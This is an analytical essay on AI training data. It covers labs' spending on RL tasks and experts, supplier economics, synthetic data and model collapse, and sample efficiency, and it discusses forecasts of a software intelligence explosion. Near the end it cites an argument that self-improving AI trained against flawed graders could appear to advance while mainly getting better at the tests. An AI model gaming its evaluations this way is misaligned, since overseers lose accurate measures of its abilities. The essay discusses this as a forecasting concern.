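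The accounts of two Chinese developers give tighter limits on how much they could have spent on data. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for research and development in the first nine months of 2025, and $86 million on everything except compute and staff. Z.ai spent $183 million and $48 million on the same categories in the first six months. The smaller amounts presumably include any data the companies bought.

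Estimates for China as a whole are less reliable. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs pay US data-labelling firms about $500 million a year. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Huxiu puts China's entire budget for advanced training data at 1–2 billion yuan (about $150–300 million). The estimates may cover different kinds of data, but both are less than 1% of the $139 billion that Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* expects Chinese companies to invest in AI infrastructure this year.

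Estimates of even one buyer's spending can differ more than tenfold. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's spending on RL environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and projected that it would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. According to press reports, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion.

### From falling costs to $100 billion a year

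PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes an OpenAI forecast, probably from 2024, in which the annual cost of acquiring training data fell from $500 million to $200 million towards the end of the decade. According to ForkLog's *Office AI*, OpenAI later planned to increase its spending on experts and RL environments from about $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030.

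The later forecast for the end of the decade is 40 times the earlier one. The two forecasts may not count the same things, since the first could be mostly licences for existing text. But labs also moved in this period from collecting existing text to paying people to make new data.

Depue expects labs to spend a combined total of more than $100 billion a year by 2030. Starting from $7 billion in mid-2026, spending would have to multiply by about 1.9 every year. Mercor is growing faster than that, but one company's growth can overstate the market's. Some of Mercor's new business may have come from Scale AI, which Kourabi and Patel say left a large gap for competitors.

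Even if data and compute are equally important, it doesn't follow that labs should invest similar amounts in both, but his forecast relies partly on that inference. A bakery needs yeast as much as flour but spends far less on yeast. Labs can also use the same data to train several models, and suppliers can sell it to several labs, which spreads the cost.

Current trends also don't show data spending catching up with compute spending. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If data spending doubled each year, it would become a smaller share of the total. The Decoder reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. At that slower pace, doubling data spending each year would keep its ratio to compute spending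 about the same.

The AI industry could probably afford $100 billion if investment holds up. Rhodium Group puts China's investment at 15% to 20% of the US level, which implies that US companies are investing roughly $700 billion to $930 billion a year. Depue's figure would be 11% to 14% of that. Whether labs would want to spend that much depends on how much they gain from better data.

### Why expensive compute can justify expensive data

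Erdil and colleagues base their warning about cheap tasks on the idea that data and compute are complements, meaning each is worth more to a lab with plenty of the other.

Their estimate of $2,400 in compute per task starts from the length of an attempt. In August 2025, a model working on a frontier task wrote about 100,000 tokens per attempt. Epoch AI had found that attempts were getting five times longer each year, so Erdil and colleagues assumed 500,000 tokens for the following year. They priced these at $15 per million, which is what customers then paid to use Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A lab that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output at such a price. The calculation is then:

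- 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per attempt
- $7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run
- $480 × 5 training runs = $2,400 over the life of the task

Suppose a lab can buy one task for $100 or a better one for $1,000, and using either takes $2,400 of compute. The total costs are then $2,500 and $3,400. The better task costs only 36% more to use, so it is worth buying if the model learns at least 36% more from it.

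The conclusion changes if compute is much cheaper. The price customers pay includes a mark-up, perhaps threefold, and many training tasks need far fewer than 500,000 tokens. If an attempt costs between 10 cents and $1, the same 320 attempts cost $32 to $320. At $100 of compute per task, the full costs of the two tasks in the example become $200 and $1,100, and the model would have to learn 5.5 times as much from the better task to justify its price. Erdil and colleagues' figure is more realistic for the hardest software tasks, where an attempt can use millions of tokens.

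Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task to train their leading models. Five months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees still put most prices between $200 and $2,000. Some very cheap tasks have also proved useful, including those that Chen and colleagues built automatically from GitHub. Erdil and colleagues sell expensive tasks, but their reasoning is sound when each task uses a lot of compute. A task's value depends on how much a model learns from it, and price is only a rough guide to that.

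### What $1 billion would buy

At current prices, $1 billion would pay for any one of the following:

| What the lab buys | Price | Amount | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL tasks | $200–$2,000 each | 0.5–5 million | The largest automatically built coding collection has 807,693 |
| Copies of websites | $20,000 each | 50,000 | OpenAI has bought hundreds |
| Experts' time | $150 an hour, of which the expert gets $100 | 6.7 million hours | 300 years of work in each of 923 US occupations is about 550 million hours |
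| Human video, filmed and processed to order | 600–800 yuan an hour | 8–11 million hours | JD.com aims for 10 million by April 2028 |

Training on 0.5 to 5 million of these tasks would also require $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute, at $2,400 per task. A lab short of chips would therefore gain little from buying all the tasks at once.

The video could cost much less if the lab accepted ordinary footage, which costs 100 to 300 yuan an hour but records the hands' movements less precisely. At that price, $1 billion would buy 22 to 68 million hours. This is one of the few kinds of data for which that sum would buy more than companies have announced plans to collect.

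Experts' time looks much scarcer. Spread evenly over the 923 occupations, 6.7 million hours comes to 3.6 years of work in each. Forethought imagined 300 years of work per occupation, which would cost about $83 billion at $150 an hour. That is within the $100 billion that Depue expects labs to spend in a year, and the cost would be lower because many of the occupations pay less than $100 an hour. But the work would also take 277,000 people a year of full-time work, and Mercor now pays 30,000 contractors, mostly part-time. So the money for broad coverage of the economy may well exist by 2030, but organising the people would be harder.

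### Why output rises more slowly than spending

Checking tasks also takes skilled people, and labs can't buy their time as easily as they buy chips. Reviewers need to know the subject about as well as the people who wrote the tasks. If three reviewers each spend an hour on every task, a million tasks take three million hours, or 1,500 people working full-time for a year. Even then, serious flaws can remain, as they did in SWE-bench Verified after three engineers reviewed each problem.

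Large suppliers charge partly for managing this work. One founder told Barber and Denain that these suppliers' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire. Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full-time, according to Huxiu. Permanent staff can learn from experience what makes a good task, but recruiting and training them takes longer than signing up contractors.

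Higher demand also raises pay. ForkLog reported that about a fifth of the contractors at Labelbox, a supplier to OpenAI, earned more than $90 an hour, and that rates for top experts were expected to reach $150 to $250 within 18 months. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let ε be the percentage by which the hours on offer rise when pay rises by 1%. Spending S is pay multiplied by hours H, so

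H ∝ S^(ε/(1 + ε)).

Doubling the budget buys 41% more hours if ε is 1 and 68% more if ε is 3, and the rest of the money goes on higher pay. The value of ε probably differs a lot between fields. Mercor seems to find writers easily, so many more would probably work for about the same pay. A lab that wants twice as many specialists in a rare disease may have to pay each of them much more, because training new ones takes a decade.

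Suppliers may also keep a growing share of the money spent on data. Mercor's gross margin, the part of its revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. 茄子 reports that the company expects 46% next year and 56% by 2030. At 33%, about $670 million of a $1 billion budget would cover direct costs, compared with $440 million at 56%. Some of the increase may come from selling software environments, which need fewer hours of expert work per sale. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds them, in July.

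Subcontracting can waste almost the whole budget. Huxiu describes a Chinese lab that ordered 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming for 50 yuan each. The main contractor kept 20 yuan and passed the work to a regional firm for 30. That firm paid campus agents 12 to 15 yuan, and the students who did the work got 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Buyers usually check only 3% to 5% of an order, so the subcontractors did the first 5% carefully and used scripts to fill in the other 95%. If only the first 5,000 items were usable, the lab paid 1,000 yuan for each, 20 times the agreed price.

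Buyers are partly to blame. A purchasing manager told Huxiu that large Chinese companies had approved big budgets for chips and data, then struggled to buy advanced chips. They still had the data budget, and reasoned that buying more data could hardly make the results worse. Labs also find quality hard to judge, and the same dataset may help one lab's model but not another's. Testing a sample before buying catches bad data but takes time and compute.

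Some delays remain no matter how much a lab pays, such as the two years needed for a long animal study or the months a court may take to approve a sale of company records.

### How much does the extra data help?

A small purchase in a new area can bring a large gain. Mercor reported in September 2026 that its specialists had written 1,928 tasks to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%, according to EconoTimes. At $200 to $2,000 a task, the training set would have cost $0.4 million to $3.9 million. Mercor sells such tasks and chose which result to publish, so other purchases may achieve less.

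Later purchases in the same area help less. The power laws from He et al. for small models, with exponents of 0.26 for tasks and 0.41 for environments, give a rough idea of how much less. The table shows how much a 14-fold increase in labs' spending, as Depue expects, would reduce the part of the researchers' error measure that training can remove. The first case assumes constant prices. In the second, ε equals 1 and prices rise, so 14 times the money buys only 3.8 times the data.

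| Money goes on | Cut if prices stay constant | Cut if pay rises (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks in the same environments | 50% | 29% |
| More environments | 66% | 42% |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows whether the exponents hold for frontier models or for office work. In this example, buying new environments while pay rises achieves nearly as much as buying more tasks in familiar environments at constant prices. This suggests that what a lab buys matters about as much as how prices respond.

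The power law also describes only fields in which the lab already has data. At the prices above, $1 billion would buy a dataset as large as Mercor's in each of 260 to 2,600 fields. This would cover much of the list of 923 US occupations, though many of those jobs involve physical work or lack a reliable grader. A lab would probably gain more by spreading the money over many neglected fields than by adding it all to its coding budget. It may still prefer coding, because customers already pay for it.

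### What if AI revenue fell?

Revenue could fall even while people use AI more. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, and its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Axios reports that businesses are questioning their AI spending, and cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 40% of companies reported cost savings below 10%.

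A leading lab could keep buying data through a short downturn. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover about two years of expenses at its third-quarter rate. Cutting data purchases would also save little. If Anthropic's revenue fell by a fifth, it would lose $3.4 billion a quarter, while all labs together pay data vendors about $1.75 billion a quarter.

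But spending on data is easier to cut than most spending on compute. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Data contracts often run for only a quarter, and a manager can cancel a project within days. Anthropic could also let some of its short-term compute contracts lapse. Short-term contracts accounted for $5 billion of its compute costs in the third quarter and are much more expensive than its long-term ones. If it then trained fewer models, it would need fewer new tasks.

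A general fall in AI revenue would hurt data suppliers sooner than the labs. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July. Mercor kept growing because other customers bought more, but in a general downturn they could all cut back at once. Mercor's spending on contractors would fall with its sales, so the company might survive, but it could lose the managers and reviewers it would need when demand returned. Mercor expects AI start-ups and large businesses to bring in more revenue than the big model developers by 2028. That would protect the company, though frontier labs may never receive the data it makes for those customers.

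Chinese labs depend less on their own sales. Their revenue covers less than 8% of this year's spending on AI infrastructure, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), so their parent companies and investors pay for most of it. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent now have negative cash flows. Chinese data budgets will probably depend more on whether these companies are willing to keep borrowing or drawing on their other businesses than on next year's AI sales.

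## Can AI make its own data, or learn from less?

AI models already write much of their own training data, and this works best when something outside the model, such as a program's tests or a real document, corrects them. Researchers can also train small models on a fifth or a tenth of the usual text if they have computing power to spare. But people learn new skills from far fewer examples than models need. Forethought expects AI to close this gap once it can do AI research. Sceptics reply that even a perfect learner needs some record of the work, and that most work isn't recorded.

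### How synthetic data can add something new

The most reliable way to make training data with a model is to have it generate attempts and then check them. If a model fixes the calendar program's leap-day bug in one of 50 attempts, it has written all 50 itself, but only the program's tests show which one is right. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel therefore describes RL as a kind of synthetic data generation. He adds that the model must already have some chance of succeeding, so labs also need experts' demonstrations in fields where it would otherwise always fail.

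A lab can also let a model think for longer than usual, then train it to give the better answer straight away. Suppose a model gets one type of yes-or-no question right 60% of the time. If it makes 25 independent attempts and takes the majority answer, it will be right 85% of the time, and the lab can train it on those answers. Researchers call repeated rounds of this process "iterated distillation and amplification". But voting can amplify mistakes. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer will be right just 15% of the time.

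A lab can also have one model rewrite a document in several forms, because the model being trained may not learn a fact from the only document that contains it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) combines rephrasing, which changes the wording, with reformatting, which turns the content into tasks such as questions and answers. It also keeps adjusting the rewriting model so that the new text focuses on what the model being trained has not yet learned.

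Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much real text such rewrites can replace. They took 200 million tokens from 164,000 web pages and had a model rewrite each page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on the original pages and the rewrites, and tested it on ordinary web text. With 32 rewrites per page, its loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41. Without the rewrites, they would have needed about 1.48 times as much real text to match this, and further rewriting seemed unlikely to help much.

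The researchers got a larger gain from the same pages by making longer documents. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one document raised the gain from 1.48 to 1.64. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting an explanation of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

These gains took about 40 synthetic tokens for every real token they replaced. At the average length of 708 tokens, 32 rewrites of every page come to about 3.7 billion tokens, and they replaced roughly 96 million tokens of real text. The rewriting model had also trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so its rewrites may have added information from that training. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think this doesn't explain the whole gain, but they didn't test a rewriting model trained on the small dataset alone.

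At larger scales, mixtures of real and rewritten text also do well. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and found that, with plenty of data, those trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than those trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Models trained only on textbooks that a model had written from scratch did notably worse on many subjects. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, April 2026) called synthetic data a standard component of language-model training and generated over a trillion tokens to compare ways of making it.

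Some small models now train only on synthetic data. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, an entirely synthetic text dataset that includes worked reasoning. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it beat the same model trained on web data by more than ten percentage points, even after the web-trained model was further trained to answer questions. Web pages rarely look like answers to test questions, so some of the advantage probably comes from the format. The result shows that well-designed synthetic text can teach a small model efficiently, but it is little evidence of whether a frontier model could learn something that the models that generated the text lacked.

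### What happens when models train on their own output?

Models can get worse if each generation trains on text written by the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested this on a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that dataset, repeating this for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles. Later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse and began to produce text that the first model would never have written.

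Training each model on the previous model's output can cause model collapse, in which rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can miss them by chance. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 contains an unusual error, and each generation writes 10,000 invoices. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, there is a 37% chance that the first synthetic set contains no such invoice. Once the error is missing from one set, no later model can learn about it, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to 73% by the fifth set.

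Keeping some real data greatly reduces the damage. When Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to all the earlier data instead of replacing that data, and their language models no longer got worse. The "real" data in this experiment was a collection of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so the benefit came from keeping a fixed, good-quality source, even one written by AI.

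They also proved the difference mathematically for a simple linear model. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, generation i adds only 1/i² as much as the first:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64.

The total error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times the first generation's, no matter how many generations follow. Real models can do worse, as in an experiment with pictures of faces, where error still rose slowly when the data accumulated and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

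Researchers still disagree about whether mixing in real data prevents collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser's team, which included Schaeffer, cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone, but cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists even when real data is mixed in.

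A lab that keeps its old data and filters new data is unlikely to see its models become useless. The loss of rare cases is a more realistic danger, and Schaeffer and colleagues say it should be taken seriously. It matters most for specialist work, where experts are often valued for recognising unusual cases, such as an odd invoice.

### Training on less text with more compute

Some researchers now study how to learn as much as possible from a fixed dataset. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on computing. With the usual settings, repeating the data or enlarging the model eventually led to overfitting. Weight decay 30 times stronger than normal prevented this, and results then kept improving as models got larger.

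Ensembles helped even more. The researchers trained several models on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and averaged their predictions. Each model seems to pick up different patterns, so three small models together did better than a single model of any size was predicted to do. The researchers estimate that all the improvements combined could match the standard method with less than a fifth of the data. That estimate assumes an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, but much of the benefit is achievable with less computing power. A single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of that ensemble's advantage.

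Their most relevant result for specialist fields comes from continuing to train a pre-trained model on mathematical text. An ensemble of models trained repeatedly on about 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the ordinary way on all 73 billion, and they put the gain in data efficiency at 17.5-fold. If other fields behave similarly, a lab could get far more from a small collection of, say, engineering reports than it would with standard training.

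Compute limits how far labs can use these methods. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that, after only a few weeks of work, an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on a billion. The ensemble had 18 billion parameters, or 180 per training token, while Chinchilla had one for every 20 tokens. At the ensemble's ratio, training on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take about 6,500 trillion parameters, so the method is far more practical for a small specialist dataset than for the whole web.

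### How far models are from people

A tenfold saving is small compared with the gap between models and people. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Qwen3 trained on 180,000 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a language model learns many more languages and subjects than any person. But models also seem to need far more practice at individual skills. Patel points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Heَ adds that self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times more data than a teenager, even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience count as training.

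One reply is that people inherit the results of pre-training done by evolution. Patel answers that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store the parameters of a frontier model. He thinks evolution more likely gave people a good way to learn, and that each person still has to learn the content.

Larger models need less data, but existing scaling laws suggest that size alone won't close the gap. An infinitely large model has no size term in the loss formula, so it can reach the same loss with a larger data term, which means less data. The refitted formula implies that such a model could match Chinchilla with about a seventh of the data, and Patel estimates about a tenth. A better training method could have a different formula, but with today's methods the gap would still be very large.

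Patel doubts that this inefficiency matters much for common office tasks. A person who had to read all of GitHub to become a competent programmer would not be worth hiring, but a lab has to train a model only once and can spread the cost over billions of uses. Sample efficiency matters more for tasks that are rare, change quickly or differ from one workplace to the next.

### Learning from context and from use

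Models already learn from a few examples placed in their context, the material they can refer to while working. An accountant can paste in three corrected reports, and the model may follow their format without any change to its parameters. Similarly, Generalist's GEN-1.5 performed simple robot tasks after one demonstration. Forethought thinks models need far fewer examples to learn in context than to train from scratch, but that learning in context is less flexible than human learning and can't continue for as long.

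One difficulty is the amount of material. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, a working year comes to about five million tokens of language, not counting video or records of what the person clicked. Besides storing the text, the model has to work out which small part of last March's work applies today. Forethought expects that solving this would require models to keep internal notes in a form richer than words.

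A model could also keep updating its parameters after release, which researchers call continual learning. It could then learn from an accountant's corrections every week, as a new colleague would. A reader of Depue's essay suggests updating a separate copy inside each company so that the AI developer never receives the private data, though each copy would then have little data to learn from.

The public debate about continual learning consists mostly of argument, not experiments. Patel has argued that the lack of continual learning is a reason to expect slower progress, while Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that he is less sceptical about many of the same points. Learning from use could bring back model collapse if a model trained mainly on its own unchecked work. Corrections, customers' complaints and failed transactions would be much more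 useful training data, because they show how the work turned out.

### Does RL on some tasks improve others?

If RL on programming also made a model much better at law, labs would need far fewer legal tasks. The clearest experiments show benefits for closely related work. In He and colleagues' study, training on more code repositories raised the success rate in repositories the model had never seen. There is also some evidence of transfer from programming to mathematics. Anthropic has made progress on simulated robot tasks with a model intended mainly for programming and reasoning. This suggests that skills can transfer to much less similar work, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the progress came from RL.

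Labs' purchases suggest that skills still transfer poorly between tasks. Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) cites Mechanize's description of an engineer spending a week on an environment to correct one weakness observed in a frontier model. Patel lists job advertisements for people to convert old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. If general RL training taught these skills, labs would have less reason to pay for such specific examples.

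This evidence is indirect. A lab might buy legal tasks even if training on programming had already taught its model most of what it needed, because customers will pay for the last few percentage points of reliability. Reed acknowledges he may be underestimating RL, but says companies would probably have demonstrated broad transfer by now if they had it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has answered similar doubts by comparing RL with pre-training in GPT-2's day, when language models were beginning to generalise. That comparison is a reason to keep testing for transfer as labs train on more kinds of task, but it doesn't show that transfer will appear.

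### Forethought's argument

Forethought divides future progress into three periods. AI first learns to do AI research, then rapidly improves AI software, and then learns the rest of the economy's jobs. Forethought accepts that missing data could significantly delay the first period, partly because labs have few records of research taste. If RL continues to transfer poorly, labs may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the researchers' work.

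The second period begins when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Forethought calls what follows a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips grows slowly. It suggests that people and AI together might then do ten times as much research work as people alone. If that work accounts for about half of software progress and computing for experiments accounts for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast as before (10^0.5).

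Forethought doesn't expect the need for data to keep growing during this period, because better algorithms need less of it and researchers can reuse the same dataset in many experiments. When AI does badly at some part of AI research, the company can observe its failures in the real setting and build tasks to correct them.

By the end of this period, Forethought expects AI to need no more examples than people do. Better training methods, in-context learning, synthetic data or a new design might make this possible. The third period would then be short, since 1,000 people in each occupation could record 300 years of work in four months. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

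For most jobs, the 300 years would be enough even for an AI that learns much less efficiently than a person. If a person becomes competent in three years, an AI could need 100 times as much experience and still have enough.

### Two costs of going beyond human data

The first problem is a lack of training data on new research techniques. Today's models learned about the transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of published explanations, discussions and programs. If AI invents a replacement, there will be nothing comparable to learn from. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a paradigm tax. AI could become as good as people at today's research, then fall behind them again when it has to use its own inventions.

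AI could write the missing explanations, but the experiments on rewriting suggest that the benefit would be limited. Thirty-two versions of each page were worth less than twice as many original pages, and a new technique might be described in only one paper at first. AI could also use the technique in thousands of programs and see which ones worked, so many of the new examples would contain real results. Forethought expects AI companies to overcome the problem, though doing so would take some time and compute.

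The second difficulty is getting good enough examples. Labs can now improve their data by paying better experts or by building tasks from complex software that people have already written. Once AI does better work than any expert, it will have to construct its own examples, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought thinks this is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An expert can already set a problem she can't solve and recognise a correct solution. But this works less well for choosing a research direction, which can't be checked quickly.

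There is some evidence that the second effect is modest. Labs' data has been getting closer to the level of the best human work for years, and if progress hasn't slowed in the fields where this has happened, running out of better human examples may not matter much. Forethought would be surprised if the two effects made the software explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement rather than the output of a model.

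### Would the explosion still accelerate?

Forethought claims that the costs slow every stage by about the same proportion, so they don't stop progress from accelerating. In its example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If each stage takes 50% longer, they last 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still a quarter as long as the first.

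The arithmetic is right if the cost is proportional. More generally, suppose stage k would take T_k months and the cost multiplies this by c_k. The next stage is still shorter as long as

c_(k+1) / c_k < T_k / T_(k+1).

In the example, the right-hand side is 4. With a multiplier of 1.5 in the first stage, acceleration would stop only if the multiplier reached 6 in the second. That could happen if examples became much harder to check as AI moved further beyond human ability. Forethought also points out that later progress could instead be faster than past trends suggest, if data has been getting harder to improve as it approaches the human level and that extra difficulty ends once AI builds everything from scratch.

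A fixed delay in every stage would instead make progress settle at a roughly steady pace. Suppose each stage needs two months of training or data collection that nobody can shorten, while the rest of the work takes four months in the first stage and falls by three-quarters with each new stage. The first three stages would take 6, 3 and 2.25 months, and later ones would approach two months but never take less. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on AI being able to shorten every necessary step, including training runs. Forethought acknowledges that for the explosion to become very fast, companies would probably have to use less compute in training.

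Limited compute could also stop the acceleration, because some improvements to training work only, or work better, in larger models with more data. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly prevent an explosion if such improvements account for half of past progress, but classifies it as a shortage of compute.

### Can AI find a much better way to learn?

AI systems can already improve training methods when the goal is easy to measure. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents spent two weeks changing the procedure that adjusts a small model's parameters. After about 10,000 training runs, the best agent's version reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, while the human record was 2,990. The improvement was only 2%, and the agents didn't have to decide which problem was worth working on.

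Past progress gives mixed support to Forethought's expectation of a much larger improvement. In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined training methods from 2019 to 2025 with datasets from the same years. Better datasets reduced the compute needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, while better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Beren Millidge's earlier *most algorithmic progress is data progress* makes a similar argument. If forecasters count gains from better data as gains from better algorithms, they may overestimate how quickly AI can improve once the best human data runs out.

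Patel and Han tested only small models, and they note that many inventions of those years were designed to make larger models possible. They also measured savings in compute, not in data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told them that automated researchers could test thousands of ways to filter and combine datasets, so this kind of progress might also speed up. The rapid savings by Kim's group and Q Labs suggest that researchers may have neglected sample efficiency while new text was plentiful.

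One reader of Forethought's essay sees a circular dependency. Good judgement in new areas of research may itself require learning from very few examples, because nobody has years of experience with a new technique. AI would then need human-like sample efficiency before it could start the explosion that is supposed to produce it. Forethought answers that AI could compensate with its speed and numbers, while people kept doing the parts of research for which there is little data. How well this works depends on how much of the research those parts make up.

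### Would the new methods work outside computing?

A training method can work in a new domain even when a model it produced does not. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered both games with the same learning method. Transformers were first developed for language, and engineers now also use them for images, sound and robots. Forethought concludes that a learning method that needs little data and was developed on digital tasks would probably work on physical and office tasks too.

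These examples show that a method can be useful in many fields, but they don't show that it will need little data in each. AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers allowed, under rules that were known exactly. Transformers for robots still train on hundreds of thousands of hours of video. The human brain is the best example of a method that is both general and efficient, and it evolved long before people studied accounting or physics.

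Forethought argues that AI companies can do better than evolution because they can test for transfer deliberately. They could develop a method on mathematics and programming, then see how quickly it learned a video game, specialist accounting software or a complicated government computer system. They would also have some real tasks to confirm the results on.

Reed doubts that a mostly isolated group of AI researchers could tell which method was best. He argues that evolution had a varied supply of real problems to select on, while AI researchers would have tests that only approximate them. He cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. AI that improved itself against flawed tests could appear to be approaching superintelligence while mainly getting better at the tests. Access to even a modest range of real workplaces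 would weaken this objection, but progress would then depend on those workplaces' cooperation.

### What nobody has recorded

Depue's objection, that no learner can extract knowledge nobody has recorded, applies even to jobs that people have written a lot about, because, as Reed points out, that writing may record almost none of the work. Source code is the programmer's work itself, but a politician's biography doesn't record the thousands of decisions that won an election. Reed compares training on such descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

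Some missing knowledge doesn't need to be recorded, because a good learner can work it out. An AI that understood accounting and fraud well might decide to compare invoice dates with delivery dates. But it couldn't learn by reasoning alone that one supplier always dates its invoices a week late, or that the warehouse manager approves certain orders by phone. It would have to ask someone, watch the work or learn from a mistake.

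Other information doesn't exist until somebody acts. Reed's example is a market, where buyers reveal what they want by what they choose. A company can't look up how customers will respond to a product that nobody has offered them, and a simulation would have to assume the answer. Similarly, in biology, even the most efficient learner would have to wait for an animal study to finish.

Forethought and Reed disagree mainly about when AI needs real-world data. Reed thinks AI must work throughout the economy before it can become broadly superhuman, whereas Forethought thinks a company could develop the learning system first and collect the examples afterwards. Recording everyday work could plausibly take only months if employers cooperated. Learning how to handle a banking crisis would take longer, because recording many workers at once could produce 300 years of recordings in four months, and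 those months might not include a crisis.

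## How should a forecaster adjust a timeline for data production?

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, best given as probabilities for different dates. Most timelines extend a past trend, and past trends already include the effect of growing data. Forecasters should change such a timeline only if they expect data production to grow faster or slower than it did before. Most office and physical jobs have no long trend to extend, so the forecaster can instead estimate how much data the job requires and how long people will take to produce it.

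### How existing forecasts treat data

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* treated data as one of four possible limits on the size of training runs. For each limit, it estimated the largest run that developers could manage by 2030, measured in calculations:

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
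| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing signals between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The lowest limit determines how large a training run can be. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It expected electricity to be the first constraint, followed by chips, and called data the most uncertain of the four limits. Its data estimate ranged from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images, video and audio but no synthetic data.

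The data range is wide in large part because, at 20 tokens per parameter, compute rises with the square of the number of tokens, so a 50-fold range in tokens becomes a 2,500-fold range in compute. At the same ratio, the run that Epoch AI considered feasible needs about 800 trillion tokens, twice its low estimate of the supply. Epoch AI's study includes a data term only for general pre-training, so a forecaster can't use it to predict when AI will be good at accounting or surgery.

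METR fits an exponential curve to models' 50% time horizons using only their release dates, so the curve has no separate term for data. Anyone who extends it assumes that compute, data and research effort will together keep producing progress at the same rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 197 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023.

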